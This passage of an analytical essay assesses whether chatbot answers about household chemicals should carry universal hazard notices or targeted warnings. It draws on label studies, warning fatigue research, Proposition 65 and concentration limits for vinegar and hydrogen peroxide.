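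Taken at face value, .39 means that 39 more people in 100 would act on a warning. The earlier calculation about mopping assumed that one reader in four would understand a notice and act on it. With the higher figure, a hundred-word notice would save time overall if at least about one reader in 225 would otherwise have a mild gas exposure, rather than one in 145. The estimated rate is still far lower, at roughly one exposure per 3,700 uses of bleach.

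A shorter warning is easier to justify by the same calculation. The sentence about flushing the toilet added 31 words, which take about eight seconds to read. It would break even if about one reader in 720 were heading for an exposure. Nobody has measured that rate among people descaling toilets, but it is surely higher than among people mopping floors, because descaling a toilet puts acid where people often put bleach.

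The meta-analysis also found a stronger effect (.49) when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for the label. A chatbot's warning about chlorine may likewise work best on someone who vaguely remembers the same advice from a poison centre. This is a little discouraging, because the case for unrequested warnings rests mostly on people who have never heard the advice.

### What people do with labels at home

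Many consumers say they rely on labels. For *Children and Parents' Awareness Regarding Potential Hazards* (2021), Tsitsimpikou, Georgiadis and colleagues surveyed 340 children aged 11 to 17 and 235 parents in Greece between May 2017 and December 2018. Labels were the main source of information about chemical hazards for both groups (mentioned by 71% of parents and 62% of children). Yet 47% of parents and about a third of children thought the chemical products they used posed no risk to health or the environment.

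Between 2008 and 2017, European labels gradually changed to the current system based on the GHS, but only 20% of the parents and 30% of the children had noticed. This suggests that people can honestly name the label as their source of information but look at it too rarely to notice a complete redesign.

Those who did look often missed differences in severity. When asked about the phrase "poses a risk to human health", 61% of parents and 70% of children did not distinguish between products that could kill, cause cancer or damage particular organs. Parents also misjudged how early their children started using chemical products, putting first use at about 15 on average, while the children put it at between eight and nine.

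Tsitsimpikou and colleagues describe this as a pilot study. They left questionnaires at the reception desks of clinics and university departments, and only about 13% of parents and 24% of children returned them. People who fill in a form about chemical safety probably care more about it than most, so the general public may do worse than these respondents did.

People with a personal reason to read labels don't always do so either. In *Between attraction and avoidance*, Klaschka (2020) analysed a 2019 survey of 1,102 German adults, of whom 219 reported that scented products made them ill in some way. Of those 219, 45% read product information to find out about fragrances, compared with 28% of the whole sample, and 55% still used perfumed products to feel more attractive.

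Klaschka also asked whether people would stop using a scented product if they knew it gave off hazardous air pollutants. In the whole sample, 48% said they would. Among those made ill by fragrances, the figure was 58%, a surprisingly small difference.

Some of this has innocent explanations. Someone who gets rashes may have found a few suitable products years ago and have no reason to read the labels again. Klaschka also points out that labels can be incomplete. Since cosmetics often carry no hazard label, these people were mostly ignoring ingredient lists rather than warnings. Perfume is also appealing enough that people may risk a headache to use it, which few would do for a drain cleaner or descaler.

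### A toilet cleaner called Conquer

Surveys can't separate the effect of a warning from the kind of person who reads it, but the experiment in *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988) could. In 1985, interviewers stopped 957 shoppers at a mall or a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and gave each a bottle with a realistic label and an invented brand name. Some got a garden insect spray and others a toilet cleaner called Conquer. The shoppers had two minutes to examine the bottle as if they were about to use the product for the first time. The interviewer then put the bottle out of sight and asked them to explain its use to a friend who had never used such a product.

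The toilet cleaner is similar to the limescale example because its active ingredients included about 9% hydrogen chloride, which forms hydrochloric acid in water. One version of the label had only directions. The other, modelled on the real brand Vanish, added hazards and precautions, including a warning never to use the product with chlorine products because the two could react to produce chlorine gas. If gas formed, users were to flush the toilet, leave, and stay away for half an hour. American shoppers could therefore read a warning about this combination 40 years ago, and people still mix the two.

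For both products, shoppers who saw the warnings mentioned over 50% more harms and precautions than those who didn't. Mentions of things not to do increased the most, more than doubling. All the shoppers had used this kind of product in the past year, so the answers from those who saw no warnings measure what people already knew. The labels added to that knowledge, which counts against the idea that warnings on familiar products are wasted. The results group the advice about chlorine with the other things not to do, so they don't show how many shoppers remembered that advice.

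The order in which shoppers remembered label information is useful to anyone writing a warning. They usually started with how to use the product, and about three-quarters of those who saw the full Conquer label began with a direction such as lifting the seat or leaving the cleaner to stand. Precautions came later, and first aid came last if shoppers mentioned it at all. After mentioning a harm, shoppers mentioned a precaution next about half the time. Magat and colleagues concluded that the harms act as cues, so that remembering "it can give off a poisonous gas" brings back "don't use it with bleach".

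This is a good reason to write "because bleach and acid together give off poisonous chlorine gas" rather than just "do not mix with bleach". It doesn't prove that giving reasons helps, since no shopper saw a label that gave precautions without them. The experiment didn't test placement either, because Conquer's warnings always appeared in their own block below the directions. People remember a product mainly through its directions, which suggests that putting each warning inside the step it concerns might work better.

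### When more text means less memory

Shoppers who saw warnings on the insect spray remembered fewer of the directions than those who saw none. The toilet cleaner showed a similar difference, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The toilet cleaner's label was shorter, and Magat and colleagues thought it was probably closer to what people could take in.

A third version of the insect spray label, modeled on a real product, kept all the warnings and added more detail about how to use the spray. Shoppers who saw it remembered fewer directions than those who saw the less crowded label, even though it had more of them. They also mentioned more harms and fewer specific things to do. The crowded label seems to have left people with a stronger feeling that the spray was dangerous but a weaker idea of how to handle it.

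A hundred-word hazard notice under a forty-word answer would be crowded in much the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because the extra text on the insect spray was about use rather than hazards. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen while the user works, whereas the shoppers had to remember Conquer's label after the product was taken away. But a user who reads an answer in the kitchen and then takes the citric acid upstairs is relying on memory too.

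The experiment also measured recall rather than behavior. Magat and colleagues chose not to watch people in their homes, since people are likely to be more careful when they know they are being observed. They argued that recall is a reasonable substitute because their other work had linked it to people's intentions, and intentions to the precautions that users of similar products took. The argument is sensible, but at each link some people could remember the advice and still not follow it.

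### What it costs to obey

Effort explains much of the gap between remembering a warning and acting on it. Visual Expert, a consultant's website about how people respond to warnings, says many studies have found that warnings are more likely to fail when obeying them has a downside. The downside can be extra work, such as walking around a lawn instead of across it, or a worse result, such as using a weaker insecticide that leaves some of the ants alive.

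Visual Expert also criticizes laboratory studies on these grounds. People in an experiment have no ants to get rid of, and being in a controlled study makes them think about safety, which is normally a minor concern when someone is busy with something else. According to the site, experiments therefore leave out one of the few influences on compliance that researchers are sure about. A consultant's summary is weaker evidence than the studies behind it, but the point fits the perfume wearers in Klaschka's survey, who would have had to give up feeling attractive.

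Following a warning about household chemicals can require anything from a quick flush to a trip to buy goggles. Opening a window is easy but becomes unpleasant in cold weather, and someone who has only bleach and vinegar may have to leave the job for another day. The correlation of .39 is probably too high for goggles but may be about right for the flush.

If two precautions would prevent similar harm when followed, a model should favor the easier one, because more people will probably follow it. A chatbot can also reduce the effort required, which a printed label can't. It can suggest citric acid instead of a strong hydrochloric acid descaler, so that the user doesn't need goggles, or make the flush the first step of the instructions, so that anyone following them also takes the precaution.

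### Disclaimers in AI answers

Researchers have started testing warnings attached to chatbot text. None of the studies described below concerns household chemicals, and most test a disclaimer about the model rather than a warning about a danger. They also show people the message only once or a handful of times, so they measure its effect before people have had much time to get used to it.

The best-known disclaimer, that ChatGPT can make mistakes, seems to do very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Half the students were randomly assigned to see a prominent version of the disclaimer with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with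 the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

The students hardly trusted ChatGPT to begin with, so the warning could not lower their trust much. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with the warning cutting the odds of a change by about half or more than doubling them. Someone asking how to clean a bin is likely to be less sceptical than a medical student defending a diagnosis, so a disclaimer might affect them more.

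A larger experiment makes that seem unlikely. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 American adults among six conditions. Most read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. The article shifted readers' views. Adding ChatGPT's standard warning about mistakes after the article changed neither their trust in AI-written information nor how much they relied on the article.

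Spearing and colleagues also tested a much more detailed message, a 174-word passage shown before the article that explained why AI systems can be biased or make things up. It lowered people's trust in AI-written information in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on them. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the passage eliminated that influence. People apparently accept that AI can be wrong without concluding that the article they are reading is wrong.

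If household advice works the same way, a sentence saying that bleach and vinegar make chlorine might stop someone from following a recipe that mixes them, but a line saying that the model makes mistakes won't. Economics is very different from chemistry, though, and a correction that contradicts an article isn't quite the same as a warning that comes with good advice.

Some disclaimers do change what people do. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures, received advice from a language model, and answered again. A disclaimer and two other ways of presenting the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but generally didn't make them better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A user warned about cleaning advice might, for example, distrust a correct dilution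 and add more bleach to be safe.

Two surveys asked people how disclaimers affected them, with unclear results. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers to health questions. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% when there wasn't. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. Accuracy affected people's trust far more than disclaimers did. Even so, 36% thought the chatbot was accurate when it attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

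Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, in bold and in a banner at the top, but with only 52 respondents, the survey could easily have missed one. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely less than the 3.40 from people who saw one in bold. Asking users whether a warning influenced them is evidently a poor way to measure its effect.

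### Telling people what to check

More specific information seems to work better than general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Listing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

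The finding about explanations matters for chemistry, where a mistaken recipe can come with a fluent explanation of why the ingredients work well together. A link to the safety data sheet would at least let a suspicious user check the recipe. Blanchard and colleagues caution that few studies of targeted information exist so far. None of those they reviewed compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one, so it is unclear whether people are naturally more careful with an answer about acid than with one about train times.

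*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a more elaborate intervention, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. After a debriefing, the 238 people who had used it scored 2.81 on average for how much they intended to rely on the advice, against 3.63 for the 250 who hadn't. The groups already differed before the debriefing, which lowered both groups' scores. These scores again measure intentions. The interface is also meant to make people reject advice, whereas a warning about bleach has to get them to follow the advice but change one thing about how they do it.

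A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could put pretend bleach in a real toilet bowl and ask people to descale it with a chatbot's help, using harmless liquids in realistic bottles. The chatbot would give some people no warning, some a hazard notice, and some the sentence about flushing first. The researchers would then count how many people in each group flushed before descaling.

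## Do frequent warnings lose their effect, and when does that outweigh a missed hazard?

The shoppers who examined the toilet cleaner Conquer saw its label once. Someone who asks a chatbot every weekend about cleaning could see the same bleach notice fifty times a year, and would probably pay less attention to the fiftieth than to the first. Whether to put a notice on every answer or a warning on only a few depends on how much attention people lose, how quickly, and why.

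### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that someone meets repeatedly, can happen even if the signal is always right. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an automatic comparison. The first sight of a warning leaves a mental model, and the brain gives less attention to later warnings that match it. The model fades with time, so attention should partly recover after a break from the warnings. A warning that looks different should also attract notice again.

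People also lose trust after false alarms because they have learned that the source's warnings are often irrelevant. If 99 bleach notices in a row had no bearing on what a user was doing, the user can reasonably expect the same of the hundredth and ignore it. Removing the irrelevant notices might change that expectation, but a week without notices wouldn't, and a red background probably wouldn't for long.

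Experiments could distinguish habituation from loss of trust. If attention falls even when every warning is relevant, and returns after a break or a redesign, the cause is habituation. To test for loss of trust, an experiment could show two groups the same number of warnings, with more irrelevant ones in one group, and check whether that group responds less. None of the field studies described below makes this comparison cleanly.

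People may also ignore warnings because they receive too much information at once. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, use "cognitive overload" for both this problem and uninformative alerts, and distinguish it from "desensitization", a declining response over time. They point out that the remedies differ. Hospitals could reduce overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look. A chatbot developer who redesigned a universal notice every month would address only desensitization, because the notice would still be irrelevant to most questions.

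### Security warnings on computers and phones

The most direct measurements of habituation come from computer security. In their first experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations.

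People's eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* reprints the abstract of an earlier brain-imaging study, which found that visual processing dropped steeply after only the second exposure.

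Someone who recognizes a warning may need fewer glances to read it, so looking less doesn't prove that they are ignoring it. The second experiment by Vance and colleagues therefore measured what people did. For three weeks, students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos, and had been told they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

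The 102 students who took part for long enough saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them to warnings that always looked the same and 47 to warnings that kept changing.

| Appearance of the warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varied | 87% | 76% |

Habituation probably explains only part of the fall from 87% to 55%. About 63% of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, so students were also learning that most warnings didn't matter. Some may have installed a risky app, seen nothing bad happen, and worried less about the next one. The 21-percentage-point gap between the groups is better evidence of habituation, because both saw the same mix of harmless and risky permissions. Both also started at 87%, so the varied warnings were no more eye-catching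 at the start.

These students saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. Someone who asked a chatbot one question a week about chemicals would take 16 months to see that many. The students' odds of refusing a risky app also roughly doubled after a day or more without warnings, so a weekly user should lose attention more slowly than they did. A professional cleaner who asks five questions a day might lose attention as quickly as the students did.

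Fixed wording can also lead people to miss new information. Vance and colleagues summarize a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A bleach notice and a citric acid notice would share a layout and much of their wording, so a regular user could easily miss the one new line. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2009 study in which people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. Someone used to scrolling past notices about vinegar might do the same with one about drain cleaner.

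A specific warning changes with the task, so one about flushing the toilet looks different from one about a gas heater. This may provide some of the benefit of varied appearance without animation. GHS phrases, by contrast, are standardized so that people recognize them.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software often displays an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that are dangerous together, as bleach and acid are. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode most drug-interaction alerts, between 56.3% and 95.6%.

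Many of these overrides are correct, so such figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than people often assume. A doctor who dismisses an irrelevant alert may have read it with full attention. Across the studies of drug interactions, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of the alerts, and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the interactions are minor.

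An alert labelled severe may still be irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for almost half the total. False alerts arose partly because the software checked too long a period for overlapping prescriptions and ignored facts about the patient, such as heart readings. A language model's hazard warning has a similar weakness when it ignores what the user has said about the task.

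Screening out unimportant warnings may help, but doctors can still ignore some that matter. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 alerts from primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest included overrides of warnings about drug combinations that raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

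Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of each kind of fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

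The researchers then followed six new reminders from their launch and found that 46 clinicians did not gradually stop responding to them. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that warnings inevitably lose their effect, though it covers only six reminders, and a drop in the first few days might not show in monthly figures. The drug alerts couldn't have shown much of a decline, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them overall.

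Other hospital evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a widely used review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that overrides of allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That increase was slow, and the alerts themselves may have changed over the nine years.

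### What happens when hospitals cut the alerts

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarizes a multicentre trial of 9,887 intensive care patients whose doctors saw alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received about 12% fewer of these combinations and spent less time in intensive care.

This trial is the closest hospital equivalent to replacing universal notices with selective warnings, and it measured what patients were given rather than how doctors felt about the alerts. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand, and the trial introduced them in the other four. The 12% therefore combines the benefit of removing poor warnings with that of adding good ones.

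Narrow alerts have also worked elsewhere. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of pharmacy software, describes a system that warned about only eight pairs of drugs. The rate at which pharmacies dispensed these pairs together fell by 31%, from 21.3 per 10,000 prescriptions in the month before the alerts to 14.7. In a randomized trial from the same review, alerts based on patients' laboratory results reduced the share of unsuitable prescriptions or doses for the targeted drugs from 49% to 33%. Neither study compared a short list of alerts with a long one, so they show that selective warnings can work but not how much worse a long list would have done.

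The quality of this research is uneven. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that only two of 13 randomized trials hid the upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants. About a fifth of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

Interviews with hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) suggest that an alert's timing matters as well as its relevance. One clinician described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and dismissing an alert about something else. Another participant felt no fatigue from their system's poor alerts because staff didn't rely on them. Similarly, users who have stopped reading hazard notices could tell a developer that the notices don't bother them.

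False alarms can also lead people to switch off a system altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Some nurses disabled or avoided the alarms. A chatbot user tired of warnings could tell the model to stop showing them, and would then miss the important ones too.

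### California's Proposition 65

California has a nearly universal chemical notice. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, businesses must warn people about exposure to listed chemicals that can cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm, unless the exposure is below a safe level. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) describes warnings on store shelves and in public garages throughout the state.

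Shoppers learn very little from the warnings. A Los Angeles Times (2020) investigation found that a product could pose a high risk, a low risk or none, whether or not it had a warning, and that no public agency checked how many warnings businesses posted. A business that leaves out a required warning can be sued, and companies paid $35 million in 829 settlements in 2018. An unnecessary warning probably brings little trouble, so businesses have a reason to warn too often.

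There is little evidence that people once paid attention to Proposition 65 signs and then stopped, although the law is a common example of warning fatigue. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65 Warning* used national surveys from 2017, 2019 and 2020. After adjustment, 41.6% of Californians knew that alcohol was linked to cancer, compared with 34.1% of people in other states. The researchers thought the original signs might have had a lasting effect.

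Californians may have known more for other reasons, and the surveys don't show whether anyone drank less. A 2018 update added a website address to the alcohol signs and came with news coverage and stricter enforcement, but it had no detectable effect on knowledge. In an Orange County Register opinion piece, a critic of the law quotes a state-funded 2015 study that found only "anecdotal evidence" about how well the warnings informed the public.

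The clearer problem is that many of these warnings were uninformative even on first reading, which changing their colour would not fix. Since 2025, amended rules have required the short version of the warning to name at least one listed chemical, according to the law firm Stinson. Shoppers can now look that chemical up, but they still can't tell from the warning how likely it is to hurt them.

Warnings can work even when shoppers ignore them, because companies may change a product to avoid having to print one. A study described in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) found this effect. The Spokesman-Review reported that many participating manufacturers removed harmful ingredients from all their products, not only those they sold in California. But Dinerstein points out in *Toxic Avenger or Label Overlord?*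 that the replacement isn't always safer.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. A developer that had to attach a long notice to every answer recommending hydrochloric acid might train the model to suggest citric acid instead. Users would benefit even if they never read the notice. But a developer can make the model prefer safer products without notices.

### Repeated warnings in chatbot answers

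Chatbot research has only recently begun to follow people beyond one session. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that used a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as invented facts or excessive flattery. The study had 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users. In the first week, the tool recorded what it would have flagged but showed no warnings. In the second week, it showed them.

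After the researchers grouped repeated flags for the same problem, the second week had 1,094 warnings, or about one for every three replies and 24 per person. Participants rated 647 of them and found 67% of those helpful. The figure was 80% for warnings about relying on a chatbot for health or legal advice, but 42% for warnings about a chatbot presenting itself as human. Participants evidently judged warnings by their subject rather than rejecting them all.

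Participants' behaviour changed less. They questioned, checked or challenged 8.7% of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Elangovan and colleagues did not report whether attention fell during the week. They paid participants a bonus of up to $40 for rating warnings, which gave them an unusually good reason to keep reading.

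The study partly supports the worry that people will treat an answer without a warning as safe. One participant said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". The tool labelled those responses "No issues detected", which is more reassuring than no label. In tests before the study, the tool's assessment of whether a conversation contained a problem matched the researchers' only 75% of the time.

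Other recent experiments repeat warnings only within a session, if at all. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot designed to take their side. A warning banner above the chat changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The conversation lasted eight turns, so the result provides little evidence about what happens after months of use.

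*AI Watchdog* (2026) found signs that warning people at the moment a chatbot used a manipulative tactic could influence their decisions, though it didn't measurably improve their ability to identify the tactic. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit, which is a reason to doubt that making users click "I understand" would make a bleach notice more effective.

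Todkar attributes the weakness of AI disclaimers partly to habituation, but the survey didn't test for habituation. The supposed evidence that people ignore banners is that they rated a banner's influence a hundredth of a point lower than that of no disclaimer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A better experiment would compare new and experienced users at the same time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

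τ = δ + Δ

Here τ is a tool's effect on people who have used it repeatedly, δ is its immediate effect on people who have not, and Δ = τ − δ is the change due to habituation. Suppose that in the third month of a trial, 10% of people who never see hazard notices take a precaution, compared with 40% of those who see their first notice that month and 25% of those who have seen notices all along. Then δ is 30 percentage points, τ is 15 and Δ is −15, so habituation has halved the notice's effect.

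The researchers could detect loss of trust by adding a group that sees just as many notices, but only on tasks where the notices are relevant. If people in that group kept responding to them, the problem would be irrelevance rather than repetition.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how warning fatigue and missed hazards trade off. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about household chemicals, and 100 of those questions involve a danger the user doesn't know about. Assume each of the 100 will end in an accident unless the user heeds a warning.

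Suppose 100 users would each have an accident unless they heeded a warning. A selective model warns 90 of them and 40% of those heed it, so it prevents 36 accidents. A model that puts a notice on every answer also reaches the other ten, but users have seen so many notices that only 25% heed it, so it prevents 25.

More generally, let *d* be the selective model's detection rate, *s* the share of users who heed its warnings, and *u* the share who heed a universal notice. For every 100 dangerous questions, the selective model averts 100 × *d* × *s* accidents and the notice averts 100 × *u*. The notice wins only if

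*u* > *d* × *s*

With these numbers, it would have to persuade more than 36% of users (0.9 × 40%). The total number of dangerous questions doesn't affect this threshold.

The same rule shows how much attention a universal notice can lose and still do better than selective warnings. Suppose 40% of users would heed either kind of warning before any fatigue. The universal notice does better as long as the proportion of those users who stop heeding it is smaller than the proportion of hazards the selective model misses.

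| Dangers the selective model detects | Accidents it averts per 100 dangerous questions | Loss of attention at which a universal notice only ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 38 | 5% |
| 90% | 36 | 10% |
| 75% | 30 | 25% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 30% | 12 | 70% |

In the app-store experiment, the share of risky apps that students refused fell by 37% (from 87% to 55%) when warnings always looked the same and by 13% when they varied. If a universal hazard notice lost attention at the first rate, it would beat a selective model only if that model missed more than 37% of the dangers. At the second rate, the threshold would be 13%. At either rate, a universal notice would be better than a model that detects half of the dangers but worse than one that detects 90%.

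This assumes that the universal notice contains the right fact, which the citric acid notice earlier did not.

People can stop paying attention to selective warnings too. If the model also warned on 5% of the 9,900 harmless questions, it would give 495 unnecessary warnings along with the 90 useful ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be useful. That is much better than the universal notice's 1%, but may still be low enough for people to stop trusting the warnings. If the share of people who heeded them fell from 40% to 30%, they would avert 27 accidents, barely more than the notice. If the model warned on only 1% of harmless questions, nearly half of its warnings would be useful.

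### Adding the reading time

Reading 10,000 notices at 25 seconds each takes about 69 hours, nearly all of it on harmless questions. The selective model's warnings take eight seconds each, so reading the 90 necessary ones takes 12 minutes, and the 495 unnecessary ones bring the total to about 78 minutes.

If a mild accident takes up four hours, as in the earlier estimate, the universal notice saves 100 hours by averting 25 accidents and takes 69 hours to read across all the questions. It is still worth having, though the selective model does better, saving 144 hours for 12 minutes of reading. If only ten of the 10,000 questions were dangerous, the universal notice would save ten hours and still take 69 hours to read. The number of dangerous questions therefore matters when reading time is counted, although it cancelled out of the simple rule.

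The notice would have to prevent about 17 more mild accidents than the selective model to make up for the extra reading time in the original example. Compared with a model that detects half of the dangers, about 37% of users would have to heed the notice, rather than just over 20%. This calculation overstates the reading time somewhat, because people who have stopped paying attention no longer spend 25 seconds on each notice.

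For severe injuries, the reading time hardly matters. Three weeks in hospital is 504 hours, so 69 hours of reading is worthwhile if it prevents a seventh of one such stay. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether *u* is greater than *d* × *s*.

Some of these quantities are much better known than others. Reading time is easy to estimate, and researchers can measure a model's detection rate by giving it questions with known hazards. They have measured the loss of attention for phone permissions and some medical alerts, but not for chemical notices in chatbot answers. Studies of product labels give a rough idea of how many people heed a warning they have seen once or twice. Nobody has measured the share of everyday chemical questions that involve a danger the user doesn't know about, and the figure of 100 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

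## Can a model state the right hazards for the product in hand?

The break-even calculation assumed that the warnings were correct, but a chatbot can warn at the right moment and still state the wrong hazard. The correct label depends on the product's strength, which users seldom mention. A label also describes only one product, whereas chlorine accidents involve two. A model may also reproduce a hazard incorrectly from its training data, or take it from the safety data sheet for a different product.

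### How strength changes the label

European regulators publish concentration limits for some common chemicals. A limit is the strength at which a hazard statement starts to apply. A supplier's safety data sheet, *Acetic acid ≥99 %, for synthesis*, quotes the limits for the acid in vinegar:

| Strength of acetic acid | Signal word | Skin and eye hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | None | None |
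| 10% to under 25% | Warning | Causes skin irritation; causes serious eye irritation |
| 25% to under 90% | Danger | Causes severe skin burns and eye damage |
| 90% and over | Danger | The same statement, in the most severe category |

Kitchen vinegar is about 5% acetic acid, so a model would be right not to list hazard statements for it. But people also use "vinegar" for cleaning vinegar, which can be twice as strong, and for vinegar essence, which some European shops sell at around 25% for diluting at home. Someone who asks how long to leave vinegar on a tap could therefore mean kitchen vinegar or a product that burns skin.

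Hydrogen peroxide, a disinfectant and bleaching agent, has more steps. Tukes' *CLH Report for Hydrogen Peroxide* (2024), from Finland's chemicals agency, sets out the official EU entry as it stood in July 2024:

| Strength of hydrogen peroxide | Hazard that starts at this strength |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Serious eye irritation |
| 8% | Serious eye damage |
| 35% | Skin irritation and respiratory irritation |
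| 50% | Severe skin burns; may intensify fire |
| 70% | May cause fire or explosion |

The 3% solution in many bathroom cabinets is below all of these limits. In *Hydrogen Peroxide 3pc MSDS*, the supplier gives it no hazard label. A model that described hydrogen peroxide without considering its concentration could warn the owner of that bottle about severe burns. It would be worse to reassure someone with a 12% solution, which can permanently damage an eye.

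Even a user who reads the strength off the bottle may not give a percentage, because some suppliers label hydrogen peroxide in "volumes", the amount of oxygen it can release. CLEAPSS's *Hydrogen peroxide*, a safety sheet for British schools, equates 18 to 28 volumes with about 5% to 8%, so a bottle marked "20 volume" is just under 6%. If a model treated the 20 as a percentage and explained how to dilute the solution to 3%, the user would end up with less than 1%, which might be too weak for the job.

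CLEAPSS also warns that a solution of this strength irritates the skin, although regulators have not classified it as a skin irritant. The limit determines what the label must include, but a product below it may still pose some risk.

The limits also change over time. In 1976, European rules classified hydrogen peroxide as causing burns from 20%. Since 2004, that warning has started at 50%, so a 25% solution no longer carries it. Tukes has proposed further changes, including replacing "Harmful if swallowed" with "Toxic if swallowed" and starting the fire warnings at 8%. An EU working group was due to discuss the proposal in April 2025, according to a notice from the consultancy Freyr Solutions, *ECHA RAC working group to review harmonised classification and labelling proposals*. A language model has probably learned from documents written under several versions of the rules, so it could mix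 them when answering from memory.

A model can't work out what is in the user's bottle from knowledge of chemistry alone. It can ask for the strength or give a conditional warning, such as "if the label says 10% or more, wear gloves and eye protection". A specific warning can include that condition, but a label-style hazard notice has to assume one strength or list several, which would make it even longer.

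### What bleach gives off

Household bleach is mostly water with sodium hypochlorite and some chloride dissolved in it. Manufacturers keep it alkaline so that it stays stable. If someone adds an acid, the hypochlorite and chloride react to form chlorine gas:

OCl⁻ + Cl⁻ + 2H⁺ → Cl₂ + H₂O

The H⁺ comes from the acid, which could be vinegar, citric acid or a descaler. Ammonia reacts with the hypochlorite in a different way and forms chloramine:

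OCl⁻ + NH₃ → NH₂Cl + OH⁻

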